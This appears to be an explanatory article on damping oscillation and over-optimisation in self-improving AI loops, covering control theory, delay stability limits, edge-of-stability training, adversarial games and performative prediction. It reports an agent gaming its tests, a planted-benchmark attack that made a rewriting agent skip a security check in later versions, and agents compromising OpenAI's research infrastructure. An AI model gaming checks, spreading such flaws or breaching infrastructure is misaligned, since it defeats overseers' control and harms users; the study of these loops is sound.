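# Damping mechanisms for self-improving systems: how to prevent oscillation and over-optimisation

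## What are self-improving systems, and what would it mean to damp one?

A self-improving system is a machine or program that repeatedly changes itself and keeps the changes that score well on some measure. Most current examples are built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a system can go wrong by swinging back and forth between corrections, by magnifying its own mistakes, or by optimising its score until the score no longer reflects anything useful. In engineering, damping is whatever makes a disturbance die away. In a self-improving system, a damping mechanism is anything that shrinks the effect of a disturbance from one round of change to the next, or that limits how hard the system optimises.

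The subject is older than modern AI. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine made of four linked electrical units. When their readings left a safe range, the units switched to new random settings until the readings stayed inside it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Unlike with the homeostat, nothing obvious would make this process settle.

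### The improvement loop

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls a language model self-improving if the process runs without continuing human correction and each round builds on the results of earlier ones. Outside graders and teacher models may still take part. Companies use different definitions, and according to an explainer in Mint, some count any feedback from an AI on the making of the next model. Under all of these definitions, a system proposes a change to itself, evaluates it, and keeps or rejects it. This cycle is the improvement loop, and one pass through it is a round.

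*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code by itself) follows written instructions but keeps submitting untested fixes. It detects this pattern, rewrites the instructions to require a test run before every submission, and tries them on coding tasks set aside for this purpose. If the results are better, it keeps the new instructions, which change how it handles every later task even though the underlying model stays the same.

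The state of this loop is whatever carries over from one round to the next, here the page of instructions. The redraft is the proposed change. The held-back tasks, with whatever marks them, form the evaluator, and the acceptance rule turns the marks into a decision. Write xₜ for the page in force at round t, x′ for the redraft and s for the test score. A plain acceptance rule is then:

xₜ₊₁ = x′ if s(x′) > s(xₜ), and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ otherwise.

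If the test is fixed and the scores are exact, the measured score can never fall under this rule, so a rising curve is weak evidence that the agent has become better at its job.

Pu and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent revises how it chooses revisions. In their example, the agent cannot change the acceptance criteria. If it could edit these limits, its safety would depend on whether it chose to keep them, a property researchers call reflective stability.

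### Feedback, gain and delay

The vocabulary of damping comes from control engineering, and a thermostat set to 20 degrees illustrates most of it. The thermostat adds heat when the room is too cold and cuts the heat when it is too warm. This is negative feedback, because the response opposes the error. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that it added heat when the room was too warm, the response would reinforce the error, which is called positive feedback.

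Gain is the size of the response to a given error, which here is how much heat the thermostat adds for each degree the room is below 20. Delay is the time the thermometer takes to register the effect of that heat. If the gain is high and the delay is long, the heater adds too much heat before the thermometer registers it, and the room overshoots. Twenty degrees is a fixed point, a state that the loop leaves unchanged. It is stable if a room at 19 or 21 degrees drifts back towards it. The backwards thermostat has the same fixed point, but there it is unstable, because even a slight draught sends the temperature further and further from 20. Damping is anything that makes each overshoot smaller than the last, such as a controller that reduces the heat as the room approaches 20.

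For the coding agent, gain is how drastically it rewrites its page in response to a given failure. Delay is the number of rounds before the consequences of a new instruction appear, perhaps as bug reports weeks later. A fixed point is a page that the agent no longer changes. The page need not be good, because the agent may have stopped only when it could not find a redraft that beat the current score.

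Positive feedback can be desirable in a self-improving system. Yang and colleagues include it in their definition, in which each round amplifies the results of the one before, and this compounding is the main attraction of self-improvement. A damping mechanism that removed all positive feedback would also remove most of the improvement.

### Three ways to fail

A self-improving system oscillates when its corrections overshoot, as in the room example. Suppose an agent skips its tests, so it instructs itself to test everything. It then runs out of time on half its tasks, so it instructs itself to work fast, and skips its tests again. The acceptance rule above would prevent this as long as the rule's test stayed the same, because a discarded page could never be accepted again. An agent that judges itself on a fresh batch of tasks each round, or on last week's complaints, could still return to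 a page it had discarded.

In self-amplification, a change makes further change in the same direction more likely or larger. An agent that follows a long, fussy page of instructions it wrote for itself may write a longer and fussier one next time. Pu and colleagues report a related experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a working agent and its own method of rewriting. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in the benchmark that led the rewriting agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Persistence is milder than growth, but nothing in the loop made the flaw fade after the planted tasks were removed.

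Over-optimisation can occur without oscillation or runaway growth. The test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal, which here is code that works for the people who use it. Suppose the agent discovers that the tests cover only a handful of inputs, and adds advice to its page to handle those inputs first. The score rises smoothly while the code gets worse. Pu and colleagues cite a similar case, in which acceptance scores rose while correctness, by an outside measure, declined. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law.

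A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. Halving the size of each rewrite may reduce an agent's swings between testing everything and testing nothing, but an agent that is steadily learning to game its tests will still succeed, in about twice as many rounds. A test that nobody can game does little to help an agent whose results arrive three rounds late.

### Measuring how far a system has moved

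The harm that a proxy does depends partly on how hard the system pushes on it, so researchers need a measure of optimisation pressure. The usual one compares the system's present behaviour with a base distribution: the spread of outputs, each with its probability, that a trusted starting point such as an earlier model would produce. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q, the KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is

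KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible output x. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as P puts more weight on outputs that are rare under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Swapping a fair coin for one that always lands heads is a move of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Suppose now that the agent drafts 16 versions of its page independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the drafts matters. Give each possible draft a number u between 0 and 1, the share of base-distribution drafts that score below it. For a single random draft u is uniform, and for the best of n drafts it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The formula then gives

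KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. The formula is exact if no two drafts tie, and ties make the true value smaller. Adding drafts increases the pressure slowly, and even the best of 1,000 gives only 5.91 nats. Repeating the selection increases it much faster. If the agent learned to write every draft the way it had written its winners, picking the best of 16 again would amount to picking the best of 256 original drafts, or 4.55 nats. A third round would amount to picking the best of 4,096, or 7.32 nats.

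KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a change of two nats towards better code scores the same as a change of two nats towards cheating.

### Where damping can act

Designers can intervene at several points in the loop. For the coding agent they are:

- The size of the change. The agent edits one sentence per round and leaves the rest of the page alone.
- The strength of selection. It drafts four versions where it used to draft 16, or picks at random from the better ones.
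- The distance from an earlier version. A penalty or a cap, often in nats, keeps its behaviour near that of a page people already trust.
- The acceptance test. A redraft has to win by a clear margin, on tasks that played no part in writing it.
- The stopping rule. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or when an independent check begins to fall.

All of these cost something, usually speed, and sometimes real improvements that a looser loop would have kept.

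### How far real systems have come

Small improvement loops already run by themselves. Each time Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. People had fixed the goal and the evaluator beforehand, which probably accounts for much of the success.

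Building a new model is a much longer loop, and people are still involved at several points. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of AI's share of that work, using a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On this scale, AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

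OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy. A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Infobae also reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some described working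 ideas out in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

It is harder to establish how much all this speeds up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can check little of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sarma, Steratore and colleagues knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026).

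The loop has looked weakest in open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents' own reviews had found many of the same problems, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing. In control terms, the error signal arrived but the gain was far too low, which shows that a loop can also fail by responding too little.

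Laboratories have begun to discuss damping at the scale of whole companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that each laboratory would not cross until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a given milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warned of drawbacks. For example, pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, so a model could become more capable during that stage without getting closer to the limit.

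Anthropic has also said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable. Unlike the delay that makes a thermostat overshoot, this pause gives measurements time to arrive before the next change begins. The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

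OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how damping one part of a system can shift activity to another. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it placed further security restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% within a week. Researchers moved to other models, and increased allocations to those models offset about 85% of the fall.

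## Why can a system that corrects its own errors oscillate?

A thermostat overshoots when its gain is high and its thermometer is slow. The same is true of any loop that responds to its own errors, and simple arithmetic gives the gain and delay at which overshoot begins.

### Overcorrection

Suppose the coding agent ought to spend 30% of its time on tests and now spends 40%, an error of 10 percentage points. Each round it rewrites its instructions, and the rewrite removes k times the error, where k is the gain. What remains is

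eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k·eₜ = (1 − k)·eₜ.

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − k, where k is the gain. With k = 0.5, the error runs 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, and the agent approaches 30% without crossing it. With k = 1.8, the multiplier is −0.8 and the error runs 10, −8, 6.4, −5.1. The agent alternates between too much testing and too little, but each swing is a fifth smaller than the last. With k = 2.2, the multiplier is −1.2 and the error runs 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3. These swings grow until a limit outside the equation stops them, such as testing time reaching zero. The loop is stable for gains between 0 and 2, and any gain above 1 makes it overshoot.

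Nobody sets the gain k directly. It is the size of the edit multiplied by how strongly behaviour responds to it, so a modest edit can cause a large overcorrection. The agent may aim to remove the whole error, which would be a gain of 1, but an emphatic new instruction can shift its behaviour by more than twice the intended amount.

### Acting on old measurements

Now let the measurement be one round old. The agent corrects today's behaviour using yesterday's error:

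eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k·eₜ₋₁.

Trying a solution of the form zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. Up to k = 1/4, both roots are real and positive, and the error dies away smoothly. Above 1/4, the roots are complex and the error oscillates. The complex roots have magnitude √k, so the oscillations shrink only if k is below 1. One round of delay therefore halves the stability limit from 2 to 1 and lowers the gain at which oscillation begins from 1 to 1/4.

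A gain of 0.5 corrected the error smoothly before, but with the delay the error runs 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25. The agent reaches its target and then cuts testing again, because its latest figure still shows 5 points too much.

For a delay of d rounds, the loop is stable exactly when

0 < k < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

At the limit, swings neither grow nor shrink, so z has size 1 and can be written e^(iω), where ω is the angle the swing turns through each round. Matching sizes in the equation zᵈ(z − 1) = −k gives k = 2 sin(ω/2), and matching angles gives ω = π/(2d + 1). A full swing at the limit therefore takes 4d + 2 rounds. *Stability of a delay difference system* (2006) credits the result to Levin and May.

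| Delay (rounds) | Gain at which swings begin | Gain at which swings stop dying out | Length of a swing at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 22 rounds |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 42 rounds |

An agent that corrects only 30% of the measured error each round will still oscillate, with growing swings, if its bug reports arrive five rounds late. The swings are so slow that someone watching for ten rounds could mistake half of one for steady progress.

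Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the same limit for neural networks that many machines train at once. Each machine computes its correction from a version of the network that the others have since changed. To test the limit, they trained an image classifier for 10,000 passes through its data with no delay, then introduced a delay and varied the step size. The largest step at which the network stayed where it was fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as predicted. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and usually speeds up training, lowered the limit further. *IGT-OMD* (2026) gives a simpler rule, to keep the gain below 1/(2d), which is safe but conservative, at about a third of the true limit for long delays.

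### The edge of stability

Ordinary neural network training is a correction loop of this kind. The loss L measures the network's error on its training data, and gradient descent moves the network's parameters θ a short way downhill at each step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where η is the step size. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the slope is λ times the distance from the bottom, so each step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηλ. The gain is ηλ, and the step has to stay below 2/λ. A network has a great many directions to move in, and the most sharply curved one sets the limit. Researchers call its curvature the sharpness.

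In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that choosing a step well below the limit does not keep training away from it. When each step uses the whole training set, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, and then it stays there. A step η of 0.01, for example, leads to a sharpness near 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. *Rod Flow* (2026) divides it into three phases: steady descent while sharpness climbs, a rough entry in which the gradient spikes, and a long period in which sharpness hovers at 2/η.

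On a perfectly quadratic valley, a step above the limit makes gradient descent diverge. Real networks can hover because their curvature varies from place to place. Damian and colleagues explained how in 2023. Suppose the parameters swing by x on either side of the valley floor, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + x·λ·u + ½x²·∇λ.

On the next step x changes sign, so the middle term cancels over a pair of steps. The last term does not cancel, because x² is the same on both sides, and stepping against it moves the network towards lower sharpness. Wider swings make this push stronger. Once sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, the push weakens, and sharpness starts to climb again. Overshooting thus acts as the error signal for a second, slower loop that regulates the curvature. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*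 (2025) draws the same contrast with the quadratic case, where curvature is constant and so cannot fall.

*Edge Flow* (2026) replaces the jagged steps of training with a smooth approximation that still reproduces the spikes in loss and the oscillation of sharpness. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold differently, from a single function of two consecutive positions, without following the dynamics step by step. For optimisers other than plain gradient descent, such as Adam, *The Road Taken* (2026) found that sharpness settles systematically away from the standard prediction, and proposed a corrected threshold that removes most of the gap. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises during training only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective step size allows it to rise.

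The push towards flatter regions of the loss surface also affects some groups of training examples more than others. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) traces this to how closely each group's gradient aligns with the direction of increasing sharpness.

This does not make a gain above 2 safe in other systems. Training hovers around that threshold because there are flatter regions nearby and the swings push it towards them. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may have no flatter region to move to.

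### A generator and an evaluator that chase each other

A small enough gain calms any single loop of the kind described so far. That stops being true when the evaluator is learning too.

For example, one model might write reports while a second learns to judge them. Let x be how much more florid the reports are than good human writing, and y the penalty the judge puts on floridness. The writer adjusts x to lower the product xy, and the judge adjusts y to raise it, so each adjustment is right given the other's current value. When the reports are florid, the judge increases the penalty and the writer tones them down. The penalty is at its highest when the prose reaches the right level, so the writer overshoots and becomes too terse. The judge then lowers the penalty and eventually rewards floridness, and the cycle repeats.

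If both move at once with step η, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η·yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η·xₜ.

Squaring the new x and y and adding them shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, per step. The pair completes a lap roughly every 63 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as far from equilibrium as it was at the start. A smaller step only slows the spiral, since 1 + η² exceeds 1 for every η. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2021) extends this result to a family of such games, in which simultaneous moves diverge at any step size.

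A weak pull towards zero reverses the spiral. Give each player a damping term of strength μ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(yₜ + μxₜ) and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(xₜ − μyₜ).

The squared distance now changes by a factor of (1 − ημ)² + η² at each step. With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, so over 1,000 steps the distance shrinks about 145-fold instead of growing 145-fold. At this η, the distance shrinks only if μ is above about 0.05. The added term pulls the players towards zero, which happens to be this game's equilibrium. If the equilibrium were elsewhere, the same term would pull them to the wrong place.

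The extragradient method avoids that by looking ahead. Each player calculates where both would be after an ordinary step, then takes the real step from its original position using the slopes at that look-ahead point. Here the writer responds to the penalty the judge is about to set. Substituting one step into the other gives xₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²)xₜ − ηyₜ, with a matching line for y, which is exactly the damped game with μ = η. The squared distance is again multiplied by 0.9901 at each step. Because the slopes are zero at an equilibrium wherever it lies, the look-ahead adds damping without moving the equilibrium. It requires two slope calculations per step.

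*A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) proves that extragradient shrinks the distance to equilibrium at a geometric rate in games of this type, and *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) allows the look-ahead and the real step to differ in size. Taking turns takes less computation but only partly solves the problem. If the judge moves only after seeing the writer's new position, the orbit in the simplest game stops growing but does not shrink. The average of the positions still settles, and *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) puts the rate at order 1/T after T steps.

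These results hold for bilinear games, where each player's payoff is linear in its own move. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) connects them to generative modelling, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The calculation shows why a generator and a learned evaluator can circle each other even with tiny steps, but because real networks are far from bilinear, it can't be used to predict whether a particular pair will.

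### A prompt optimiser that swung from everything to nothing

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes a small improvement loop that went wrong on hospital records. The system, Pythia, repeatedly rewrites the prompt that tells a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, how to decide whether a clinical note records a given symptom. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes for shortness of breath (present in 23%), chest pain (12%) and the brain fog of long COVID (3%). Pythia learned from 200 of the notes, and the researchers checked every version of the prompt on the other 200. Pythia started with only the symptom's name and had seven rounds to improve the prompt.

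Each round, Pythia first measures the prompt's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other notes it correctly leaves unflagged. Pythia works on whichever is below its target, starting with sensitivity if both are. One agent explains each mistake that lowers that measure, and another rewrites the prompt to prevent such mistakes. Pythia also tracks the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged notes that are real cases, and is low if either is low. If F1 falls, Pythia returns to the previous prompt and treats the failed one as an example to avoid.

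For brain fog, sensitivity on the held-back notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0. At rounds 3 and 6 the prompt caught no cases at all, yet its accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%, because almost every note was negative. Cagan and colleagues describe a spiral in which a push for specificity destroyed sensitivity, the attempt to recover sensitivity went too far the other way, and the swings grew. The F1 scores on the held-back notes were:

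| Symptom | First round | Last round | With guiding agent | Expert word list | Best round in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.058 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 (round 6) |

They conclude that the loop is less stable for rarer symptoms. The result for brain fog fits this, since its F1 fell by 64% between the first round and the last. The other two results don't fit, because F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, and by only 17% for chest pain.

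The team tried two remedies. One was a guiding agent that stepped in whenever a round brought no improvement and told the system to try a different approach. For brain fog, this produced an F1 of 0.47 on the notes Pythia learned from and zero on the others. Compared with the first round, results with the guide were worse for two symptoms and no better for the third. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's own summary, attributes this to intensified oscillation, whereas the paper reports that the guide reduced oscillation on the learning notes but made the prompts fit those notes too closely. The gap between 0.47 and zero supports the paper's explanation.

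The second remedy was a selector that let all seven rounds finish and then picked the version with the highest F1 on the learning notes. It avoided every collapse and beat the expert word list on two of three symptoms. However, it chose round 1 every time, so it succeeded by discarding the other six rounds of self-improvement. The highest past score is also always partly luck, and for brain fog the selector missed a much better prompt in round 2.

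A gain above 2 produces the spiral that Cagan and colleagues describe, in which each correction overshoots further. Pythia's rule may make this worse because it doesn't shrink the rewrite as the error shrinks. A loop that always moves a fixed amount towards its target never settles, and ends up moving back and forth across it. For a rare symptom, that fixed amount can be very large. Brain fog appeared in 3% of the 200 held-back notes, or about six cases, and one new exclusion in the prompt could make the system miss them all.

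The timing fits less well. In the simple model without delay, an overshooting error changes sign every round, and with a one-round delay a full swing takes more than four rounds. Performance on brain fog collapsed every third round. But two collapses are too few to establish a rhythm, and with only six cases, each miss lowers sensitivity by 17 points, so chance could explain much of the movement. Some of the collapsed prompts may also have been drafts that Pythia then abandoned under its rule about falling F1. Capping the size of each rewrite or adding more positive cases would separate these explanations, but Cagan and colleagues report neither test.

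The model may explain why the selector was safer than the guide. The selector's choice never feeds into the next prompt, so it cannot set off another overcorrection. The guide fed its reaction to each noisy score back into the loop. Cagan and colleagues argue instead that the guide gave the system more freedom to overfit, while the selector chose among prompts written without knowledge of its criterion. The last claim is not quite right, because Pythia's rule for going back a round already used F1.

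### Loops with no target

Many loops have no measured error, such as one in which a language model rewrites a text and then keeps rewriting the result. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) sorts such loops into three classes. A contractive loop eventually stays within one cluster of similar meanings. An oscillatory loop keeps moving among a few clusters, and an exploratory loop never settles into any.

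To test the scheme, Tacheny ran one 8-billion-parameter model for 50 rounds, starting from a sentence about music connecting people. A prompt to make the sentence more fluent produced a contractive loop, in which each round's output was very similar to the last. A prompt to summarise the sentence and negate it produced an exploratory loop. Neither loop oscillated. The test shows that the prompt can change the class, but it gives little evidence of how common each class is, because it used only one model and two prompts chosen as extremes.

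Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing can make a text alternate between two sets of similar wordings. They had eight models paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds and compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.81 in English, on a scale where 1 means identical. Odd-numbered versions also resembled one another more than they resembled even-numbered ones, so the high score didn't just mean that the text had stopped changing. The alternation persisted when the researchers varied the prompt at random, switched between models or increased randomness. They suggest that it arises in tasks that can be undone, because paraphrasing a paraphrase can produce the original.

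Tacheny's fluency prompt was also a form of paraphrasing, but it contracted. The results probably differ because Tacheny compared meanings, while Wang and colleagues compared spelling. The meaning of a loop's output can settle while the wording still alternates between two versions.

Some self-correcting loops settle. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each. The share of text that changed in round t followed 0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070. Apart from minor changes to punctuation and phrasing, which levelled off at about 0.7% of the text per round, each edit was about 40% of the size of the previous one. A loop with a gain of 0.6, which corrects 60% of the remaining error each round, would shrink its edits at the same rate. With randomness switched off, every abstract reached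 a version that the model left unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. A separate model judged ten of the final versions and preferred all ten to the originals.

A small edit can break a working program. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two smaller models to fix bugs in competition programs, showing them only the current version each time. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation, restored it in the next round, and kept alternating indefinitely. When it started from correct programs and made one edit at a time, it broke working code in 29% of rounds and repaired broken code in 6%.

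Making one edit at a time produced more and longer cycles than rewriting the whole file, even though it is the obvious way to take smaller steps. Small edits limit how much the program changes in each round, but they don't make the model less likely to report bugs that aren't there. Wang-Lin and colleagues also suspect that whole-file rewrites keep the logic consistent, so later rounds have less to compensate for. Keeping a record of past versions would address this failure more directly, because the loop could stop when it returned to an earlier version.

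Cycles can even appear when nothing is being corrected. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked language models to mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. In 87% of the runs, more than 93% of mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared, often through short cycles. A classical method that swaps in random pieces of code did not do this. The likely cause is the models' preference for a few familiar forms, and turning down the gain on an error signal would not help, because there is no error signal. (The narrowing that occurs when models train on their own output is a related problem.)

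### The price of damping

A lower gain prevents overcorrection by making each correction smaller, but real errors then last longer. With a gain of 0.5, the coding agent removes 99% of an error in seven rounds. With a gain of 0.05, it needs 90 rounds. If the right amount of testing keeps shifting by v points per round, the agent never catches up. Its error settles at v/k, where k is the gain, which is 2v at the higher gain and 20v at the lower.

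The slower agent is less affected by noise in its evaluator. If each measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ, the agent's behaviour jitters around the target by σ√(k/(2 − k)), where k is the gain. The jitter is 0.16σ at a gain of 0.05, 0.58σ at 0.5, and 3σ at 1.8. An evaluator with six positive cases therefore calls for a lower gain than one with thousands.

Delay also slows a system's progress, even with careful tuning. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) shows that on simple quadratic problems, gradient descent with delayed measurements does no better than taking one step and waiting for its result before taking another. A loop whose results come five rounds late therefore runs at about a sixth of its normal speed. Anthropic deliberately accepts a similar slowdown by waiting 14 days before using a new model in its research.

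Wang-Lin and colleagues show that too much damping can stop a system from correcting real errors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of their two models, they found a pattern of activity that tracks whether the model judges code to be buggy. When they turned it down, the endless fixing stopped and every correct program stayed correct, but the model repaired none of the broken ones.

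## When do the effects of each improvement die out, and when do they grow?

An agent that overcorrects moves in the right direction but too far. In other loops, each change prompts another in the same direction, and making smaller corrections doesn't help. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory, has the simplest examples of both kinds of loop.

A bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will default, then charges risky-looking borrowers more interest. The extra interest makes them more likely to default, so next year's records show more defaults than the ones the model learned from. Feedback can also make a prediction wrong. If a navigation app predicts a fast trip, drivers crowd onto the route and slow it down. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the owner of such a model keeps retraining it on the latest data.

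An improvement loop is in this position whenever its changes affect the evidence for the next round. If the coding agent becomes careful and slow, its users may save it for difficult jobs, and the next batch of complaints will come from difficult jobs. (Training on a model's own output is a special case with problems of its own.)

### The convergence condition

Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people use that model. Each round of retraining picks

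θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, which makes it a fixed point of the loop. Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the model moves by one unit. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
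- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as the model varies. A loss with a large γ is a steep-sided bowl.
- Smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. (Perdomo and colleagues put the same limit on movements of the model, but the argument below doesn't need it.)

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. If two models are one unit apart, the data they give rise to differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βε. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, that difference in slope moves its minimum by at most βε/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the models by at most βε/γ. If this factor is below 1, the gap shrinks towards zero, and every starting model converges to the same one.

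Perdomo and colleagues found cases at or above γ/β in which retraining never settles. They also built a simulator from real credit records, in which loan applicants adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to suit the bank's current model. In a version with two adjustable features, retraining settled near the best model when applicants responded weakly and oscillated when they responded strongly.

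### Partial steps and penalties

The theorem uses only the size of ε, but the choice of remedy depends on its sign. Suppose the model is a single number θ that predicts a value z, with loss ½(z − θ)², and z responds to the prediction as z = 1 + εθ, where ε may be negative. For this loss, β and γ are both 1. Retraining minimises the loss by setting θ′ = 1 + εθ, and the fixed point is 1/(1 − ε).

When ε is −1.2, as on the crowded road, retraining from a starting value of 0 gives 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and 1.59. These values alternate above and below the fixed point at 0.455, and each is 20% farther from it than the last.

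One remedy is to move only a fraction α of the way to the new answer:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)θₜ + α(1 + εθₜ).

This multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − 2.2α, so it is a correction loop with a gain of 2.2α. Such loops are stable for gains below 2, which means any α below 0.91. With α = 0.5, the model goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.45, then 0.455. The fixed point is the same for every α, because retraining would not change a model that is already there.

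Another remedy is to add a penalty of 0.5 × θ²/2 to the loss, which raises the curvature γ from 1 to 1.5. Retraining then gives θ′ = (1 + εθ)/1.5 and multiplies each miss by −0.8, so the loop now converges to θ = 0.370. The data equal 0.556 at that point, so the model is permanently wrong by about 0.19.

Now let ε be +1.2, as with the bank. Starting from 0, retraining gives 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the values keep climbing. There is still a fixed point at −5, but every round moves the model further from it. A partial step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 + 0.2α, which exceeds 1 for every positive α. Moving a tenth of the way therefore slows the growth from 20% per round to 2% but doesn't stop it. The penalty does stop it, because it lowers the multiplier to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, which is below 1. The model then settles at 3.33, where the data equal 5.

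| Response of the data | Plain retraining | Half steps | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = −1.2 | Alternates and diverges | Converges to 0.455 | Converges to 0.370 |
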